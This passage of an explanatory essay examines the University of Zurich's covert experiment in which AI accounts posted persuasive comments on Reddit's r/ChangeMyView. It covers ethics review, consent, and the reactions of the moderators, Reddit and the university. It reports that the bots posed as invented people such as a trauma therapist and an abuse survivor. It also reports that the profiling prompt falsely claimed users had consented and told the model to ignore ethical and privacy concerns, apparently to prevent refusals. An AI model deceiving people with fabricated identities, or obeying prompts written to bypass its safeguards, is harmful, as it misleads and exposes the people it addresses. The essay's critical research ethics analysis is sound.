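Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin told The Atlantic that the experiment's main finding, that AI is more persuasive than most people, matches the results of laboratory studies. The later experiments with debaters and canvassers also support it. The moderators argued that this agreement with laboratory work meant the experiment had shown nothing new. They were largely right about whether AI can write arguments that people find convincing, because OpenAI had already tested that.

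The argument for the experiment's value as field evidence is that its participants were unsuspecting. The University of Zurich told the moderators that the project "yields important insights". Researchers can conceal which partner is an AI and still get consent, as Hackenburg's 2026 study did. But his participants were paid for their attention, and his team has questioned whether people would sustain such demanding conversations outside a survey. On CMV, people chose to read long AI comments, and some said their views had changed.

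Jaidka and Ahmed also defend studying the released comments, though not the decision to post them. They argue that ignoring the episode would leave researchers debating AI persuasion in the abstract. Goel questions whether findings from persuasion studies would hold amid the insults, partisan hostility and misinformation that surround political beliefs elsewhere, since most studies take place without them. The Reddit data can't answer this because CMV is also unusually civil.

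Tom Bartlett, who wrote The Atlantic's article on the experiment, told NPR (2025) that the researchers were trying to understand "a really important phenomenon". He predicted in the article that the accuracy of their conclusion "will probably never be fully assessed", because they had agreed not to publish. The release of the unlabelled comments has not made a full assessment possible.

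## Consent, oversight and the responses of moderators, Reddit and the university

### What the ethics committee reviewed

*Can AI Change Your View?* states that the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study. The university's own account is more guarded. The Ethics Committee of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, seven months before the first comment appeared, as one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in political debate. It was the only one of the four that involved AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. (The Atlantic dates the committee's involvement to spring 2025, but the approval number that the moderators published, 24.04.01, fits the earlier date.)

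The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to a university spokesperson in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The committee's recommendations are not binding, and the university holds researchers responsible for what they then do.

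The advice to inform participants "as much as possible" could be read as permission to tell them afterwards. In Reddit comments quoted by Ho, the researchers maintained that the committee had "acknowledged that prior consent was impractical". A covert experiment with invented identities could not have followed the advice about rules, however, because CMV banned undisclosed AI comments and Reddit banned deceptive impersonation.

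The CMV Mod Team also said that the committee had authorised "values based arguments", and that the researchers switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" during the experiment without consulting it again. The researchers may have made that decision earlier, because the registered plan already contained the instructions for guessing members' traits. If the moderators are right that the committee wasn't consulted, it had no chance to assess the profiling of people from their posting histories, one of the more intrusive parts of the study.

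The researchers had told the moderators about a provision that allows a group of studies to be submitted to the committee before the details of each one are settled. The moderators thought this carried a high risk of abuse. The provision would explain how a study could pass review in April and look quite different by the time it ran.

### Who was responsible

The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the study only after leaving. It said that no Zurich researchers or students were involved in the project while it ran, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers.

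The lead researcher's reported departure is hard to reconcile with the formal warning. The faculty's ethics commission told the moderators that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a warning. Nathalie Huber, a university press officer, confirmed the warning to Retraction Watch. Neither outlet explains what effect a warning has on someone who has left, or whether "lead researcher" and "principal investigator" mean the same person.

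Even if the university is right about the dates, the study began as one of its projects. An employee conceived it and the faculty's committee reviewed it. The researchers cited the committee's approval when they wrote to the moderators in March 2025. The university's account raises the question of whether an approval given to an employee still covered a study that started after the employee had left.

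Dominika Blonski, Zurich's data protection commissioner, told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university, the faculty or individuals had conducted the research, and that she had to establish this before deciding whom to investigate. She had not yet opened a formal investigation, but press reports that the team had profiled Reddit users concerned her.

### The complaint and what came of it

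The moderators sent the university a list of demands. Some of them got a partial answer, though not always from the university.

| What the moderators asked for | What followed |
|---|---|
| Advice against publication, and any steps available to prevent it | The ethics commission declined; the researchers later gave up publication themselves |
| A review of how the study gained approval | The commission reported an investigation, and the university later promised a detailed one |
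| A public apology from the university | The researchers apologised; the university's statements to the press contain no apology |
| Stronger oversight of AI experiments on people | The commission promised stricter review |
| A rule that researchers get moderators' explicit permission before interacting with users | The commission promised to coordinate with communities beforehand |

The last promise falls short of the demand, since researchers can coordinate with a community and still go ahead over its objections.

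The commission said that it had no legal power to stop the researchers from publishing. It also wrote that the project "yields important insights", that risks such as trauma were "minimal", and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

That position changed within days of becoming public. On Monday 28 April, two days after the moderators' post, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced that Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. By the next day, the university was telling reporters that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. The timing suggests that the outcry or the legal threat persuaded them after a private complaint had failed to.

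The researchers then offered the forum a "full and deeply felt apology" and wrote that they had permanently stopped using the data. In the passage that Research Live quoted, they insisted that they had acted in good faith and expressed regret for "the discomfort that the study may have caused", but did not concede that it was wrong to deceive people.

By then the researchers were receiving "dozens of death threats", one of them wrote to Giovanni Spitale, a scholar at the same university who studies AI disinformation. The researcher asked him to keep their identity secret for their family's safety. Spitale, who shared the message with The Atlantic, opposes experimenting on Reddit users without their knowledge. The moderators had withheld the researchers' names from the start and removed comments that speculated about who they were. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that the experiment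 had left him feeling violated. He also thought that the researchers were "well-meaning" and right about the dangers of AI, but had gone about the work in the wrong way.

Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced the outcome of the legal demands or the internal investigation. It is unclear whether Blonski ever opened a formal investigation.

Reddit took further measures against bots after the experiment, but it is unclear how far the experiment prompted them. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had refined its automated detection as a result of the incident. In early May 2025 the chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that Reddit would use outside services to check that users were human. Gülen (2025), in *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify*, presented this as a response to the experiment. But the reasons given in the announcement,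 as quoted by Social Media Today, were keeping Reddit human and meeting "evolving regulatory requirements", and the plan also included age checks. In March 2026 Reddit made a further announcement about verifying suspect accounts, covered in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots*. The experiment may have hastened these plans, but regulation and the general growth of bots were sufficient reasons for them.

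### The case for going without consent

The researchers argued that an "unaware setting was necessary" to learn how people would respond to a real propagandist. They said that a team member had reviewed every comment, that none advocated harmful positions, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also called CMV "an ethical scenario" because its members ask for arguments against their own views.

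This last point has some merit, because people who post on CMV, unlike people scrolling through a news feed, have invited strangers to change their minds. But that invitation was subject to the subreddit's rules, which banned undisclosed AI. Asking for counterarguments also doesn't mean agreeing to have a program study one's last 100 posts and comments.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said an ethics committee can waive consent only if the risk is low, no other method is available, and the knowledge is worth the waiver. She said researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data, and that research in a community needs permission from whoever is in charge of it.

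Hurst counts a study as low-risk if it exposes people only to the risks of daily life. She thought the account posing as a trauma therapist probably kept this study from qualifying, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. A defender of the study could fairly reply that members already read strangers' accounts of abuse on Reddit, some of them invented. But that reply doesn't address the profiling, or the chance that someone would answer a fabricated account of rape by confiding a real one.

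The review of comments was a weaker safeguard than the researchers made it sound. The registered plan allowed the review to happen shortly after a comment was posted. Comments that passed review included a detailed first-person story of statutory rape and an accusation that members of a religious group had caused the deaths of hundreds of innocent people. The researchers may have meant that no comment urged anyone to do harm, but a comment can distress readers even if it doesn't do that.

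Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the "low risk" label. She wrote on Bluesky, in a post quoted by Retraction Watch, that the forum's reaction was itself evidence of harm. Researchers who deceive people are supposed to tell them afterwards, so distress at the news is a foreseeable effect of the design and belongs in the assessment of risk, even if members became upset only because they found out. Nobody knows how many members suffered more than anger, because the 1,500 or so comments under the moderators' post came from people who chose to write, and nobody surveyed the OPs who had received the AI replies.

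The researchers' best argument for proceeding without consent was that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they are "unaware of persuasive attempts". That argument applies only narrowly to CMV, where everyone expects persuasive attempts because the rules require every root-level comment to be one. The members did not know that an AI had written some of these comments and that researchers were tracking the results.

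Researchers can hide the first of these from people who have agreed to take part in a study, as Hackenburg's team did when it concealed which partners were AI. They can also disguise a study's purpose. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation in Ireland, wrote in a 2023 article quoted by Swissinfo that some research would be impossible without such deception. They said researchers should still tell people at the outset that they are in a study and get their explicit consent to use their data.

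Even experiments that persuade people towards false beliefs don't require secrecy. In the four studies reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants consented after a warning that some information might be inaccurate, and they knew they were talking to an AI. Everyone the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing before leaving.

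A later field experiment tested hidden persuasion more directly. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Unlike the Zurich experiment, this study hid the persuasion inside a chatbot rather than behind a made-up person. If the result holds elsewhere, it suggests that a forum where people ask to be persuaded is a poor guide to how hidden persuasion affects everyone else.

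The remaining part of the argument for not seeking consent is that CMV's members had their own reasons for being there and did not know anyone was studying them, which no experiment with consent can fully reproduce. Whether those conditions were worth having depends on what the team could learn from them.

Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, although consent is central to research ethics because it supports people's autonomy. The study's subject was important, but its design did much less to justify the deception, since it had no randomised human comparison and far too few posts to detect a plausible effect of personalization. Dominique Sprumont, president of the research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, considered the study's quality "more than dubious" and said that "bad science is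 bad ethics". His principle is sound because people put at risk for research are owed a study that can produce the knowledge it seeks.

The researchers did better on debriefing. They wrote to the moderators soon after the experiment ended and asked to inform the members. The moderators caused most of the delay, because they wanted to give the university time to answer their complaint. But the message the moderators quoted included no way for OPs to withdraw their data, and the team had already written up its results.

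The study clearly fails the permission condition. Hurst explained that the rule was originally meant for rural communities but applies equally to a school, where researchers ask the administration before they arrive. She would have treated the moderators the same way. The moderators wrote that they would have refused, which may be why nobody asked them. Requiring permission does give volunteers a veto over research on a public problem, but only over experiments on their own forum, and CMV's moderators had a record of helping researchers who approached them first.

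Hurst would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing, but she conceded that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. The Zurich committee advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules. Doing so would have prevented the experiment as it was run, so the main weakness of the advice was that the researchers could ignore it.

### Two kinds of deception

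The researchers' defence explains why they concealed the AI, but not why the accounts needed false life stories. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), an early guide to using bots in experiments, notes that disciplines disagree about deception and that economics generally forbids it. In surveys, economists and research participants found explicit lies less acceptable than omissions. Failing to mention that an LLM wrote a comment is an omission, while "I'm a male survivor" is a lie. The team could have concealed the AI but banned false personal claims, which would have made its results easier to interpret.

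The profiling instructions falsely stated that users had consented. 404 Media reported that they also told the model to "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The likely purpose of the false statement was to keep the model from refusing. No forum member read it, so it deceived none of them, but it shows that the team knew consent was relevant to the profiling. It is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that user safety and transparency had guided "every decision".

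Several scholars compared the case with Facebook's emotional-contagion study, published in 2014. For one week in 2012, the company altered users' news feeds to test whether seeing more positive or negative posts would change what they wrote themselves, and found a slight effect. Facebook's users had not agreed to this either, and the company later admitted that it had handled the study wrongly. But Facebook rearranged posts by users' real friends, while the Zurich accounts posed as invented people and spoke directly to individuals. Fiesler told The Atlantic that the Reddit case "felt a lot more personal". Amy Bruckman, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied online communities for more than twenty years, called it the worst violation she had seen in internet research, "no contest".

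### Harm to the forum

Ethics committees usually consider the effects on each participant, but the moderators argued that experiments like this one also affect communities. CMV works because members assume that the person arguing with them is sincere, and that assumption can weaken even if no single AI comment hurts anyone. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't debating bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

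A reader of Retraction Watch replied that the trust had been misplaced, because bots could already get into CMV and the researchers had only revealed a weakness that others were free to exploit. This is a reasonable argument for testing a forum's defences with its moderators' agreement, but not for four months of covert posting, which added to the problem it exposed. No one seems to have measured whether members posted less or trusted one another less afterwards, so the damage to CMV is plausible but unproven.

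In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an international network of researchers, argues that the harm extended beyond the forum to the marginalised people whom the accounts impersonated, and so misrepresented, and to researchers in general. It points out that technology companies have used earlier scandals to justify restricting outside research while they continue to experiment on their own users. The Coalition asks ethics boards and journals to be more vigilant, and regulators to require openness about experiments on the public, whether scientists or companies run them.

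### Whether to publish the results

The moderators opposed publication because they believed others would break forum rules if researchers could do so and still be rewarded with a published paper. The commission considered suppressing the results disproportionate, since the experiment was over and withholding them would undo none of the harm while depriving the public of whatever it could learn from them.

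Both arguments have merit, and the moderators' is stronger on the question of credit, because a career benefit might tempt other teams to do the same. Community distress has also led researchers to withdraw work. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper whose authors reported ethical approval but retracted it after complaints, with an apology to the community.

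Giving up the paper also meant a loss of knowledge, which was worse because the researchers' draft was already circulating and newspapers had repeated its claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. Not publishing did little to stop the claim from spreading, but it removed the peer review and fuller reporting that might have corrected it. The team could have given its anonymised data, including the deltas and the condition behind each comment, to independent researchers without publishing under its own name. Others could then have checked the figures without the team getting credit.
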